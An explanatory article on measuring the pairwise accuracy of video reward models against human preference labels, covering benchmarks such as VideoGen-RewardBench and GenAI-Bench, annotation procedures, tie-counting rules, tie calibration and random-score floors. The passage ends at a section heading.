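# Accuracy of video reward models on held-out human preferences and newer generators

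## How video reward models are tested against human preferences

A video reward model is a machine-learning model that scores AI-generated video clips to predict which ones people would prefer. The clips come from generators, which are models such as OpenAI's Sora, Kuaishou's Kling and Tencent's HunyuanVideo that make a short video from a written prompt. To test a reward model, researchers show people two clips made from the same prompt, record which one they prefer, and count how often the reward model scores that clip higher.

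Generators need this kind of scoring because the quality of their clips varies widely, even for the same prompt. Most of them start from random noise and remove it in steps, so each new draw of noise produces a different clip. *VBench-2.0* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes clips in which a person bites into food that stays whole, or moves their legs without moving forward. People notice such faults, but having them rate clips is slow and expensive.

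The simplest use of a reward model is to score several clips made for the same prompt and keep the best. A more ambitious use is training. In *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a reward model called VideoReward and tried several ways of using its scores to improve a generator. Direct preference optimisation uses the scores to sort pairs of clips into better and worse, then trains the generator towards the better clips and away from the worse. Reward-weighted regression trains the generator on example clips, each with a weight that grows exponentially with its score. Reward guidance adjusts each unfinished clip, step by step, in the direction that raises the score, without changing the generator.

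Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *IsoVRBench*, used another method, group relative policy optimisation. The generator makes eight clips for each prompt, the reward model scores them, and training reinforces the clips that score above the rest of their group. One pass through the 12,303 training prompts requires about 98,000 scores, which no panel of raters could supply in time. Li and colleagues also point out that a generator trained this way improves only in the respects that its reward model detects. If the scores reflect something other than what people like, the generator will learn to produce that instead.

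### What a reward model puts out

Most current video reward models are built on vision-language models, which take in images or video together with text and normally answer in text. The reward models use only a sample of a clip's frames. For a 5.1-second clip of 81 frames, Li and colleagues list 10 sampled frames for VideoReward and, for three rival models from 2024, 8 (LiFT), 24 (VisionReward) and 48 (VideoScore). Depending on the model, the output is a continuous score, a checklist total or a piece of text, which affects how right and wrong answers are counted.

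VideoReward gives a continuous score. Liu and colleagues built it from a vision-language model with two billion parameters, adding a regression head, a small layer that turns the model's internal state into a number. It scores each clip on visual quality, motion quality and text alignment (how well the clip fits the prompt). To get these scores, the researchers insert three markers into the input, one for each. The markers for visual and motion quality come after the video but before the prompt, so the prompt cannot influence those two scores. The marker for text alignment comes after both. The overall score is the average of the three scores, after rescaling.

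A regression head can learn from ratings or from comparisons. VideoScore learned from ratings: people gave marks to single clips, and training shrank the squared gap between the mark and the score. VideoReward learned from comparisons, through a version of the Bradley–Terry model that makes room for ties. The plain Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns a difference between two scores into a probability. If clip A has score r_A and clip B has score r_B, then

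P(people prefer A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If two videos have equal scores, the model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring video a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the model to fit these probabilities to the recorded human choices as closely as possible.

Some video reward models combine many separate scores into one continuous score. In *MJ-VIDEO*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a model that gives each clip 28 scores, for features such as the number of objects, flickering frames or distorted limbs. Another network then uses the clip and the prompt to set how much each score counts toward the total.

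According to Liu and colleagues, VisionReward answers 64 yes-or-no questions about a clip, and the final score is the weighted average of the answers, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. In an invented version with three questions, sharpness might have a weight of 0.5, smooth movement 0.3 and steady lighting 0.2. A clip that passes on sharpness and lighting but fails on movement would score 0.7, as would any other clip with the same three answers, however different it looks.

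LiFT generates its scores as text. It rates the fidelity of the video, the smoothness of the motion and the match with the prompt from 1 to 3, and adds a written critique. Liu and colleagues averaged the three ratings for their overall test. General-purpose models such as GPT-4o can serve as judges in the same way. Tong and colleagues had them choose among ten verbal grades, from "Extremely Poor" to "Outstanding". In *GenAI Arena*, Jiang, Ku and colleagues (2024) asked for no scores, only whether the first clip was better, the second was better, both were good, or both were bad.

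Video reward models differ greatly in how finely they score clips. On a benchmark of 15,047 clips, Li and colleagues found that VideoReward produced about 15,000 distinct scores, while LiFT produced ten and gave 40% of the clips the same score. Scores that coarse often result in ties, so the evaluation needs a rule for counting them. A model that writes its score as a digit can still be made to give finer scores. For their general-purpose judges, Li and colleagues averaged the digits from 0 to 9, weighting each by the probability the model assigned to it. A judge that assigns 60% to 7 and 40% to 8 therefore gives a score of 7.4 instead of 7.

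### Preference pairs and pairwise accuracy

Reward models are tested on preference pairs. Each pair consists of two clips for one prompt and a human label that marks the first clip as better, the second as better, or the two as equal. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs on which the reward model's ranking matches the label. The ten invented pairs below exclude ties and include continuous scores from an imaginary model.

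| Pair | Score of clip A | Score of clip B | Higher score | People chose | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | A | A | yes |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.5 | B | B | yes |
| 3 | 1.1 | 1.0 | A | B | no |
| 4 | 0.4 | −0.6 | A | A | yes |
| 5 | −0.9 | −0.1 | B | B | yes |
| 6 | 0.7 | 1.6 | B | A | no |
| 7 | 0.2 | 0.0 | A | A | yes |
| 8 | −1.2 | −0.7 | B | B | yes |
| 9 | 1.3 | 0.9 | A | A | yes |
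| 10 | 0.1 | 0.6 | B | A | no |

The model matches the human choice in seven of ten pairs, so its accuracy is 70%. Accuracy depends only on the order of the two scores within each pair. The model missed pair 3 by 0.1 points and pair 6 by 0.9, but both misses count equally. Adding five to every score, or doubling them all, would leave the accuracy at 70%. Scores are also not compared between prompts, so it doesn't matter that the better clip in pair 8 scores −0.7, lower than the losing clip in eight of the other nine pairs.

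Random guessing scores 50% on average. On a test of only ten pairs, though, it gets seven or more right about one time in six, so a score of 70% is hardly evidence that a model does better than guessing. The usual 95% margin of error around a score of 70% is about 9 points either way with 100 pairs and about 3 points with 1,000.

Human preferences are noisy too. Li and colleagues collected three rounds of choices on the same 240 comparisons, all between clips from three closely matched generators. On average, two rounds agreed on 59.4% of the comparisons, while random choices would agree on half. Even an ideal reward model would have mediocre accuracy on such close pairs, because people barely share a preference for it to predict. Measured accuracy therefore depends partly on how different the clips in each pair are and whose choices are used as labels.

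### Where the clips come from

Studies of video reward models repeatedly use the same four sets of human labels, and Li and colleagues still used all four in October 2026.

| Test set | Pairs | Prompts | Generators | Clip length | What people labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenAI-Bench | 1,891 | 508 | 10, mostly early | 2–2.5 s | overall preference |
| VideoGen-RewardBench | 26,457 | 420 | 12, from 2024 | 4–6 s | visual quality, motion quality, text alignment, overall preference |
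| MJ-Bench-Video | 5,421, of which 1,085 for testing | 5,421 | 5, plus those in an older dataset | – | 28 criteria, 5 aspects, overall preference |
| VBench-2.0 labels | 11,029 without ties | about 70 per dimension | 4, from 2024 | 5–10 s | 18 dimensions, each on its own pairs |

GenAI-Bench has the oldest videos. Its ten generators, among them ModelScope, AnimateDiff and Stable Video Diffusion, are all open models, and most of the clips are around 320 by 512 pixels. Liu and colleagues count either six or seven of the ten (their text and table differ) as older than Sora, which OpenAI presented in February 2024 and the field treats as a dividing line. Jiang and colleagues report about 1,100 video votes in their release, while the figure of 1,891 pairs comes from Liu and colleagues, who presumably used a later and larger version.

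Liu and colleagues built VideoGen-RewardBench because they thought such clips were no longer very informative about current generators. They took 4,923 clips from VideoGen-Eval, a public collection with output from nine closed and three open generators, and formed 26,457 pairs themselves, or 63 per prompt out of a possible 66. Each clip appears in about eleven pairs, so a reward model that badly misjudges one clip gets several pairs wrong. The margin of error is therefore wider than it would be for 26,457 independent pairs. Several of the researchers belong to the Kling team at Kuaishou, and Kling is one of the generators in the set.

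The VBench-2.0 clips are the longest, at 5.0 to 10.1 seconds, and come from HunyuanVideo, CogVideoX-1.5, Sora and Kling 1.6. VBench-2.0 is a benchmark for generators, with automatic scores on 18 dimensions such as human anatomy, camera motion and complex plot. Zheng and colleagues collected the human labels to check those scores, not to test reward models, and they compared each generator's share of wins rather than the result of each pair. Others later turned the same labels into a pairwise test, but they do not always use the same portion. Li and colleagues give 11,029 pairs for one comparison and 2,494, from four dimensions, for another.

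Tong and colleagues assembled the 5,421 pairs in MJ-Bench-Video in three ways. They took 1,496 from SafeSora, an older dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harm, and made 2,015 by running prompts through four text-to-video models. The remaining 1,910 began as pairs of still images from image-preference datasets, which they animated with Stable Video Diffusion. In these converted pairs, about a third of the set, both clips come from the same generator. The other three test sets compare clips from different generators.

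Tong and colleagues filtered 42,809 pairs down to the 5,421 in the test. First, GPT-4 removed clips unrelated to their prompts. Then GPT-4 and two open models, InternVL2-26B and CogVLM2, scored every clip from 1 to 10 on five aspects. The researchers removed pairs if either clip scored below 5 on all five aspects or if both clips got the same score on every aspect. Finally, people removed pairs of very poor quality and pairs whose clips looked too much alike. The clips in the remaining pairs should therefore be easier to tell apart than those in randomly drawn pairs. InternVL2-26B and CogVLM2 were also later tested as judges on pairs that their own scores had helped select.

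Kling 1.6, among the newest generators in any of the four sets, dates from the end of 2024, so by late 2026 the clips were about two years behind what generators could produce.

### Who supplied the labels

The labels in GenAI-Bench come from the public through GenAI-Arena, a website run by Jiang and colleagues. A visitor types a prompt or picks a stored one, sees clips from two unnamed generators side by side, and votes for the left clip, the right clip, a tie, or "both are bad". The site discards votes cast after the generators' names are revealed. Each pair has only one visitor's vote, with no second vote to check it against.

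To check how reliable such votes were, the researchers reviewed a sample of 350 from the image and video tasks. They excluded 47 items with unsafe content or technical faults, and judged 231 of the remaining 303 votes clearly reasonable (76%), 51 debatable (17%) and 21 wrong (7%). A model that always chose the option most people prefer would match all of the clearly reasonable votes, perhaps half of the debatable ones and none of the wrong ones, which puts the ceiling on accuracy at roughly 85%. The researchers were reviewing their own dataset and the sample was small, so the true ceiling could be somewhat higher or lower, but it is still well below 100%.

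For VideoGen-RewardBench, Liu and colleagues hired and trained professional annotators and gave them written guidelines with reference examples. The guidelines define visual quality as what can be judged from a still frame, such as clarity, detail and plausible bodies, while motion quality includes stability from frame to frame and consistency with physical laws. Text alignment covers subject, action, setting, style and camera movement. Three annotators independently judged each pair of videos on every dimension and overall. When they disagreed, an additional reviewer decided the final label.

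This is the most careful of the four procedures, but its labels don't show how much people disagreed about a pair. A pair on which three people agreed at once gets the same kind of label as one the reviewer had to decide, and a reward model loses the same credit for getting either wrong.

For VBench-2.0, Zheng and colleagues followed the procedure of *VBench* (2023), an earlier benchmark for generators. Four generators each make a clip for the same prompt, which gives six pairs, and the two clips in each pair are shown in random order. Annotators are told to judge only the dimension being tested. If they are asked which clip looks more like a Van Gogh, they should pick the one that does, even if the other is prettier. The labels therefore don't record overall preference. As for disagreements, Zheng and colleagues mention several rounds of quality assurance.

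Tong and colleagues describe the people who labelled MJ-Bench-Video only as human annotators. For each pair, the annotators graded both clips as good, average or bad on 28 criteria, then graded the five aspects to which the criteria belong (alignment with the prompt, safety, fineness of detail, coherence and consistency, bias and fairness). They then chose the better clip on each aspect and, finally, the better clip overall. Someone who has just given dozens of grades may well reach a different overall verdict from a GenAI-Arena visitor who glances at two clips and picks one. The dataset contains 303,576 criterion grades for 10,842 clips, exactly one per clip and criterion, so it doesn't show whether annotators ever disagreed on a grade.

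Tong and colleagues set aside 1,085 pairs for testing in MJ-Bench-Video, but their results for overall preference seem to come from a much smaller set. Seven of the twelve percentages they report match, after rounding, whole numbers of pairs out of 118, and Li and colleagues, who used the same benchmark in 2026, give its size without ties as 116. The reason for the smaller size is unclear. With 116 pairs, an accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 8 points, so two models could differ by 5 points by chance alone. The margin is about 2.5 points for the 1,270 GenAI-Bench pairs on which people chose a winner.

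### Names that are easy to confuse

Two benchmarks named GenAI-Bench appeared in June 2024. The one relevant to video reward models is the collection of votes from GenAI-Arena by Jiang and colleagues. The other, by Baiqi Li and colleagues, tests whether images and videos follow compositional prompts, which combine several elements. Some papers cite the compositional benchmark when they mean the arena votes. *IsoVRBench*, by Li and colleagues, does this, although the GenAI-Bench in its tables has ten video generators, as GenAI-Arena does. Readers who follow such a paper's citation to check an accuracy figure will find the wrong dataset.

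Models and test sets have similar names. VideoReward is a model, and VideoGen-RewardBench is the test set that Liu and colleagues published with it. Similarly, MJ-VIDEO is the model and MJ-Bench-Video is the test set.

*VideoRewardBench* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), without the "Gen", is unrelated to the benchmarks above. Each of its 1,563 items has a video, a question about it and two written answers, and the model being tested has to pick the better answer. A high score shows that the model can grade text about videos, but doesn't show whether it can tell a good generated clip from a bad one.

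## How ties are counted

People often label the two clips in a pair as equal, which is a human tie. A reward model may give both clips the same score, which is a model tie. A model can tie on a pair where people clearly preferred one clip, or give different scores to clips that people labeled equal.

The same problem came up earlier in machine translation, where researchers test metrics (programs that score translations) against human judgments. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) sorts all pairs into five groups, and the same groups work for video.

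| Group | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| C | preferred one clip | scores that clip higher |
| D | preferred one clip | scores the other clip higher |
| T_m | preferred one clip | scores both equally |
| T_h | labelled a tie | gives different scores |
| T_hm | labelled a tie | scores both equally |

Four ways of turning these counts into an accuracy are in use for video reward models.

| Rule | Accuracy |
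|---|---|
| Drop human ties, count model ties as wrong | C / (C + D + T_m) |
| Drop human ties, settle model ties by coin flip | (C + T_m/2) / (C + D + T_m), on average |
| Drop human ties and model ties | C / (C + D) |
| Keep all pairs and allow "tie" as an answer | (C + T_hm) / (C + D + T_m + T_h + T_hm) |

In an invented test of 100 pairs, humans rated 30 as ties, and C = 40, D = 15, T_m = 15, T_h = 20 and T_hm = 10. The same model's accuracy is 57%, 68%, 73% or 50%, depending on which way of counting ties is used, in the order listed in the table.

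Liu and colleagues report two accuracies for each model. The ties-excluded accuracy leaves out pairs that people judged to be ties, and the ties-included accuracy keeps every pair. When they compute the ties-excluded accuracy for LiFT, which often ties, they break the model's ties by coin flip. Li and colleagues count model ties as wrong in their main results and drop them in an appendix. For a model that almost never ties, such as VideoReward, these three ways of handling model ties give practically the same number.

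### Three-way accuracy

Deutsch and colleagues proposed the last formula in the table to give translation metrics credit for predicting ties, which the statistics then in use, variants of a rank correlation called Kendall's tau, did not do. The formula gives the share of all pairs for which the metric correctly predicts a tie or which translation is better. Their human scores came from expert translators, who marked down each translation for its errors. Among pairs of German translations of the same English sentence, 53% had equal scores, mostly because neither translation contained an error.

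They illustrate the difference with six items and two metrics.

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human score | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Metric 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Metric 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Six items make 15 pairs. The six pairs among items 1 to 4 are tied in the human judgments, and the other nine have a winner. Metric 1 gets all six ties right and eight of the nine winners, since it reverses only items 5 and 6. Its three-way accuracy is 14/15, or 93%. Metric 2 gets all nine winners right but none of the ties, so it scores 9/15, or 60%.

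Without the human ties, metric 2 moves ahead of metric 1, with 9 out of 9 against 8 out of 9. Both results are valid. If higher scores are better and the task is to pick the best of the six items, metric 2 correctly gives item 6 the top score, while metric 1 gives it to item 5. But metric 2 also ranks items 1 to 4, which people found equal, so a generator trained on its scores would be optimized for differences that people don't care about.

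### Tie calibration

A model with continuous scores almost never gives two clips exactly the same score, so by the three-way formula it would get nearly every human tie wrong. Deutsch and colleagues therefore choose a threshold, ε, and treat any two scores no more than ε apart as a tie. They call the search for the best threshold tie calibration. It works as follows:

1. Count the five groups with ε at zero, so that only identical scores are model ties.
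2. Sort all pairs by the gap between their two scores.
3. Raise ε to the next gap in the list. The pairs with that gap become model ties and move to T_hm if people also tied, or to T_m if they didn't.
4. Recalculate the three-way accuracy.
5. Repeat until every pair is a model tie, then report the highest accuracy found along the way.

For metric 2 in the example, the search has six steps.

| ε | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
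|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct pairs out of 15 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 7 | 6 |

Raising ε to 1 turns five pairs into ties. Three are human ties, which metric 2 now gets right, and two are pairs it had ranked correctly and now gets wrong. Metric 2's calibrated accuracy is 10/15, or 67%. Metric 1 is most accurate with ε at zero, so its accuracy stays at 93%.

The threshold applies to each pair separately, so two clips can both tie with a third without tying with each other. With ε = 1 and scores of 1, 2 and 3, the first clip ties with the second and the second with the third, but the third beats the first. The method also assumes that a gap of a given size means the same at the top of the scale as at the bottom. Deutsch and colleagues tried relative gaps instead and found little difference.

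### What random scores achieve

Random scores average 50% accuracy when human ties are dropped, but when ties are included, the average depends on how many human ties the test contains.

Let p be the share of human ties, and let q be the share of pairs that the threshold turns into model ties. Random scores have nothing to do with the labels, so a model tie is equally likely on any pair. On human ties, the model is right with probability q. On decided pairs, it has to avoid a tie, with probability 1 − q, and then picks the right clip half the time. In total,

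accuracy = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)/2.

For a given p, this is a straight line in q, so the highest value is at one of its ends. Calling everything a tie (q = 1) gives p, and never calling a tie (q = 0) gives (1 − p)/2. Calibration picks the better of the two, so the floor for a model with no information is

floor = max(p, (1 − p)/2).

The floor is lowest when a third of the pairs are human ties, where it is 33.3%.

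Liu and colleagues tested random scores as a baseline. Their appendix gives the expected value as max(1/2, p), which can't be right because four of their five random results with ties are below 50%. Random scores got 33.67% on GenAI-Bench. On VideoGen-RewardBench, they got 41.86% for overall preference, 47.42% for visual quality, 59.07% for motion quality and 37.25% for text alignment.

With the correct formula, these results reveal how many human ties each set of labels contains. For motion quality, only p can exceed 50%, so about 59% of the pairs are ties. The other three VideoGen-RewardBench figures each have two possible solutions:

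- **Visual quality:** 47% or 5%. VideoReward is right on 75.66% of decided pairs, so with only 5% ties it would have scored about 72% with ties included, even without a threshold. It scored 59.68%, so the answer is 47%.
- **Text alignment:** 37% or 25%. Calling everything a tie is always an option, so no calibrated model can score below p. LiFT scored 33.79%, which rules out 37%.
- **Overall preference:** 42% or 16%. LiFT scored 39.08%, which rules out 42%.

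Correcting for luck raises the tie shares slightly, to 26% for text alignment and 16.8% for overall preference. The random scores were right on 50.40% and 50.30% of decided pairs, respectively, instead of the expected 50%.

The public labels agree on overall preference. *VideoScore2* (2025), which introduces a later scoring model of the same name, uses the 25,234 pairs in the public release, about 1,200 fewer than Liu and colleagues describe in their paper. Li and colleagues count 20,997 decided pairs in the same benchmark, which leaves 4,237 ties, or 16.8%. On GenAI-Bench, people chose a winner in 1,270 of 1,891 pairs, so 33% are ties and the floor is almost as low as it can be.

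The next table sets the ties-included accuracies that Liu and colleagues report against these floors.

| Labels | Human ties | Floor | VideoScore | LiFT | VisionReward | VideoReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion quality | 59% | 59.0 | 59.05 | 59.04 | 59.03 | 66.03 |
| Visual quality | 47% | 47.4 | 47.41 | 47.53 | 47.43 | 59.68 |
| Text alignment | 26% | 37.0 | 37.24 | 33.79 | 46.56 | 53.80 |
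| Overall preference | 17% | 41.6 | 41.80 | 39.08 | 56.77 | 61.26 |
| GenAI-Bench, overall | 33% | 33.6 | 49.03 | 37.06 | 51.56 | 49.41 |

A program that answered "tie" for every pair would match VisionReward's 59.03% accuracy on motion quality, and it would match VideoScore and LiFT too. VisionReward has some ability to judge motion, since it is right on 60.98% of decided pairs, those where people chose a winner. But on an average pair, calling a tie has a 59% chance of being right, while naming VisionReward's preferred video has only about a 25% chance. Even a model that was right on every decided pair would have only a 41% chance of being right when it named a winner. Naming a winner raises accuracy only if human ties are much rarer among pairs with large score gaps, and VisionReward's gaps evidently don't separate the pairs that well.

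When ties are included, a higher percentage on one dimension than on another doesn't mean that the model judges the first better. VideoReward's highest figure on VideoGen-RewardBench is 66.03%, for motion quality, but that is 7 points above the floor, its smallest gain. Its 61.26% for overall preference is nearly 20 points above the floor.

LiFT falls below the floor on text alignment and overall preference because calibration can create ties but can't remove them. The floor assumes continuous scores, which allow the search to produce no ties. LiFT starts with many ties, and most of those on decided pairs lower its accuracy.

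The public leaderboard for *VideoGen-RewardBench* also gives each model a single average of eight accuracies, four without ties and four with ties. In February 2025 the averages were 67.12 for VideoReward, 57.32 for VisionReward, 50.38 for LiFT and 48.11 for VideoScore. Random scores averaged 48.22, so chance on this measure is about 48 rather than 50, and LiFT was about two points above it.

Machine translation has the same problem. On the English–German data, Deutsch and colleagues included a metric that predicts a tie for every pair, and it scored 53.4%, against 60.5% for the best of 17 real metrics. They suggest also reporting the share of predicted ties that are real (precision) and the share of real ties that the metric predicts (recall). A model that always answers "tie" would then be easy to spot, because it would have perfect recall on ties but would never pick a correct winner.

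### Choosing the threshold on the test set

Tie calibration can be criticised for using the test labels to set its threshold, since tuning on test labels normally makes results look better than they would be on new data. Deutsch and colleagues reply that the threshold serves only to make metrics with and without ties comparable, and that each metric gets the best threshold for the same data. They add that other evaluations also optimise on the test set, such as speech translation tests that split the text into sentences in the most favourable way.

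They then tested one metric, BLEURT-20, with a threshold from another year's data. For English–German, the best thresholds for 2021 and 2022 differed by 0.03, and using the wrong year's threshold changed the accuracy by about 2% of its value. For Chinese–English, the best threshold for 2021 was close to zero, and neither year's threshold worked well for the other. They suspect this is because only 23% of the 2021 pairs had tied human scores, compared with 41% in 2022.

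Fitting the threshold to noise seems to be a minor problem on large test sets, because calibration adjusts only that one number. On GenAI-Bench, random scores were right on 49.84% of decided pairs, so without a threshold they would have scored about 33.5% with ties included. Calibration raised this to 33.67%, a gain of about 0.2 points from fitting noise in 1,891 pairs. On a set of about 100 pairs, the gain could be much larger.

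The failure on the Chinese–English data matters more in practice. Calibrated accuracy measures how well a model could do if someone already knew the right threshold for those clips. Tie shares on VideoGen-RewardBench range from 17% to 59% depending on the question people answered, so a threshold that works for one kind of label may well fail on another.

### Fixed margins

The alternative is to set the margin in advance. *VideoScore2* counts two clips as tied if their scores differ by less than 5% of the model's score range. Under this rule, the older model VideoScore v1.1 scores 16.79% on VideoGen-RewardBench. Human ties make up the same share of the public labels, so the model must have tied practically every pair.

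Its scores apparently lie too close together for that margin. Li and colleagues found the same model right on 57.4% of pairs in this benchmark after dropping ties, so the scores do contain some information. If the model had never predicted a tie and had kept that accuracy, it would have scored about 48% with ties included. The fixed margin avoids tuning on the test set, but it penalises models whose scores span only a small part of their scale.

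*FIRM-Video* (2026), another reward model paper, uses a different rule for overall preference on MJ-Bench-Video. Average scores within 0.5 of each other count as a tie, and a correct answer earns 1 point on a decided pair but half a point on a human tie. If each pair counts as one in the denominator, a model that answered every pair correctly would score 90% on a test with 20% human ties.

Researchers also use margins when they compare generators with a reward model. *Diffusion-DRF* (2026), a paper on a method for fine-tuning generators, uses VideoReward's scores to count wins, ties and losses, and treats score gaps under 0.2 as ties. A wider margin would produce fewer wins and losses from the same clips.

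*WorldReasonBench* (2026) applies a margin to the labels instead. It labels a pair as a tie if the clips' scores differ by less than 0.1, and records whether both clips were good (170 pairs) or both bad (389). Ties make up about 9% of the preference set, partly because the researchers kept all pairs with small score gaps and discarded most of those with large ones.

### Wrong, dropped or decided by coin flip

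IsoVRBench has no human ties because each pair compares a clip with a deliberately degraded version of it, so only the treatment of model ties can change the results. Li and colleagues report averages for nine reward models both with ties counted as wrong and with ties dropped. The coin-flip column below is each model's score with ties counted as wrong plus half its tie rate, so it is accurate to about 0.3 points.

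| Model | Pairs tied | Ties wrong | Ties dropped | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoReward | 0% | 73.3 | 73.6 | 73.3 |
| PickScore | 0% | 69.7 | 69.7 | 69.7 |
| UnifiedReward-Flex-9B | 2% | 68.4 | 69.8 | 69.4 |
| UnifiedReward-2.0-8B | 2% | 68.1 | 69.5 | 69.1 |
| VideoScore v1 | 7% | 66.2 | 70.3 | 69.7 |
| VideoScore v1.1 | 5% | 64.5 | 67.5 | 67.0 |
| VisionReward | 21% | 58.0 | 71.3 | 68.5 |
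| VideoScore2 | 27% | 47.9 | 64.8 | 61.4 |
| LiFT | 61% | 19.5 | 50.7 | 50 |

Dropping ties instead of counting them as wrong moves VisionReward from seventh place to second. PickScore, which scores each frame separately and almost never ties, falls from second to fifth, though its accuracy doesn't change. Only VideoReward, VideoScore2 and LiFT keep their places. If coin flips decided ties, VisionReward would be sixth, but little more than a point would separate second place from sixth.

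Li and colleagues count ties as wrong because people can see the difference between the clips, and a model that ties has failed to rank them. This is reasonable for IsoVRBench, since human raters agreed with the intended answer on 96% of the pairs they checked. But it lowers the score expected from guessing. A model that ties on a share t of pairs and guesses on the rest gets (1 − t)/2. For LiFT, which ties on 61% of pairs, that is 19.5%, the same as its average score. LiFT is therefore right about half the time on the pairs it ranks, although its average looks far below the benchmark's stated chance level of 50%.

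Counting ties as wrong also means that a trivial change can raise a model's accuracy. Adding a tiny random number to each score would break all the ties, and about half of them would come out right. Deutsch and colleagues showed this effect with an older statistic that treats metric ties as errors. Breaking ties at random raised the statistic for MaTESe, a metric with very coarse scores, from −0.46 to about 0.15.

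Dropping ties has the opposite weakness, because it can leave the hardest pairs out of a model's score. VisionReward's two scores for each type of pair show that it tied on about 42% of pairs where the worse clip was the original with its segments shuffled, but on only about 3% of those where a particular weaker generator made the worse clip. When it did choose between clips in the shuffled pairs, it was right 47.4% of the time. Dropping its ties therefore mostly removes pairs on which it would have had to guess.

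Deutsch and colleagues found a similar loophole in machine translation. They rounded the scores of a strong metric, Metric-X, so coarsely that all the translations of some sentences tied. The correlation for those sentences was undefined, so the standard procedure left them out of the average. This improved the metric's result considerably, although rounding had only removed information.

Breaking ties with a coin flip avoids both problems. Adding noise to the scores gains nothing on average, and a tie on a hard pair earns the same half point as a guess. The coin flip also matches what happens when someone uses the model to choose between two clips and has to pick one even if their scores are tied.

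### Why coarse scores tie

LiFT has ten possible scores, and it gives the same one to 40% of the clips in IsoVRBench. If the two clips in a pair were drawn independently, both would get that score 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), and Li and colleagues calculate that 25.8% of pairs would tie across all ten scores. The actual rate is 61.3%, because the clips in a pair share a prompt and most of their content and so tend to get the same score. VisionReward's checklist has many more possible totals, but two similar clips can still tie because they can easily get the same answer to every question.

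General-purpose models that write their score as a digit also produce many ties. Li and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model, wrote the same digit for both clips in about half of a sample of 200 pairs. GPT-4.1 did so in 17–20% of a sample of 60 pairs. When asked for a number between 0 and 1 with two decimals, Qwen3-VL-8B used only nine different values and still tied on 54% of pairs.

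Taking the average of the possible digits, weighted by their probabilities, removes most of these ties. For example, two clips for which the model would write a 7 may have averages of 7.40 and 7.45, so the second clip wins. With this method, each judge tied on fewer than 1% of pairs.

Fractional scores can break a tie in favor of the wrong video, and their benefit varies between tests. *VideoScore2* reports an ablation (a comparison that changes one part of the model at a time) that replaced whole-number scores with fractional ones. Accuracy with ties included rose from 30.22% to 50.60% on preference pairs from T2VQA-DB, a dataset of rated videos, but only from 51.19% to 51.53% on VideoGen-RewardBench.

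### Training on ties

Human ties can also be used in training. The plain Bradley–Terry model has no place for them, so Liu and colleagues trained VideoReward with an extension that the statisticians P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper published in 1967. It adds a parameter θ, greater than 1, which sets how common ties are:

P(people prefer A) = e^r_A / (e^r_A + θe^r_B)

P(people prefer B) = e^r_B / (e^r_B + θe^r_A)

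P(tie) = (θ² − 1)e^r_A e^r_B / [(e^r_A + θe^r_B)(e^r_B + θe^r_A)]

The three probabilities add up to 1. When θ = 1, the probability of a tie is 0 and the formulas reduce to the plain model. The paper by Liu and colleagues misprints the first line, attaching θ to r_A instead of r_B in the denominator. With their setting of θ = 5, the misprinted formula would never give clip A more than a 20% chance of winning, however much better it was.

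The correct version gives these probabilities for θ = 5:

| Lead of clip A | People prefer A | Tie | People prefer B | Plain model: people prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 67% | 17% | 50% |
| 1 | 35% | 58% | 7% | 73% |
| 2 | 60% | 38% | 3% | 88% |
| 3 | 80% | 19% | 1% | 95% |

Under the Bradley–Terry extension for ties, a tie is most probable when the two scores are equal, so training on a pair that people judged a tie pulls its scores together. Plain Bradley–Terry training does not do this. On Liu and colleagues' validation pairs, the plain model scored many human ties far apart, as if one clip were clearly better. With the extension, the score gaps for ties clustered near zero.

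The formula also gives a threshold that doesn't depend on the test labels. With θ = 5, a tie is the most likely of the three outcomes when the raw scores differ by less than ln(23/5), or about 1.53. This threshold would work only if ties were about as common in the test as the formula assumes. Liu and colleagues used tie calibration instead.

Their ablation compares the two training methods on VideoGen-RewardBench, with everything else the same.

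| Labels | With ties: plain | With ties: extended | Without ties: plain | Without ties: extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual quality | 52.33 | 60.52 | 77.10 | 76.31 |
| Motion quality | 59.43 | 64.64 | 73.50 | 72.40 |
| Text alignment | 53.06 | 53.55 | 71.62 | 72.12 |
| Overall preference | 61.22 | 61.50 | 72.58 | 73.39 |

On visual quality, accuracy with ties rises by 8.2 points, while accuracy without ties falls by 0.8. On motion quality, accuracy with ties rises by 5.2 points and accuracy without ties falls by 1.1. People judged about half or more of the pairs to be ties on these two dimensions. Ties are less common on text alignment and overall preference, where no figure changes by more than a point. Changes that small may be due to chance, since Liu and colleagues report a single result for each version.

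The extension therefore makes the model much better at recognising when two clips are equally good, but hardly changes how well it picks the better one. These two abilities can differ widely. On motion quality, the plain model is right on 73.50% of decided pairs but scores 59.43% when ties are included, less than half a point above always answering "tie".

The same ablation includes a model trained on ratings of single clips instead of comparisons. On visual quality, it is more accurate than the plain Bradley–Terry model when ties are included (54.23% vs. 52.33%) but less accurate when they are excluded (73.61% vs. 77.10%).

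## Accuracy on one dimension and accuracy overall

VideoGen-RewardBench has separate labels for visual quality, motion quality, text alignment and overall preference, and each accuracy figure compares a model's scores with one of these sets. The overall label is a judgment of its own, not a total of the other three, so a clip can lose on visual quality and still win overall. (The dataset card for *VideoGen-RewardBench* expands the abbreviation TA as "Temporal Alignment", but the annotation guidelines define it as text alignment.)

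A reward model may not score what people were asked to judge. VideoReward has no overall preference score, because the people who labelled its training pairs judged only the three dimensions. Testers must then choose which score to compare with which labels, and Liu and colleagues chose differently for different models.

### Matching scores to labels

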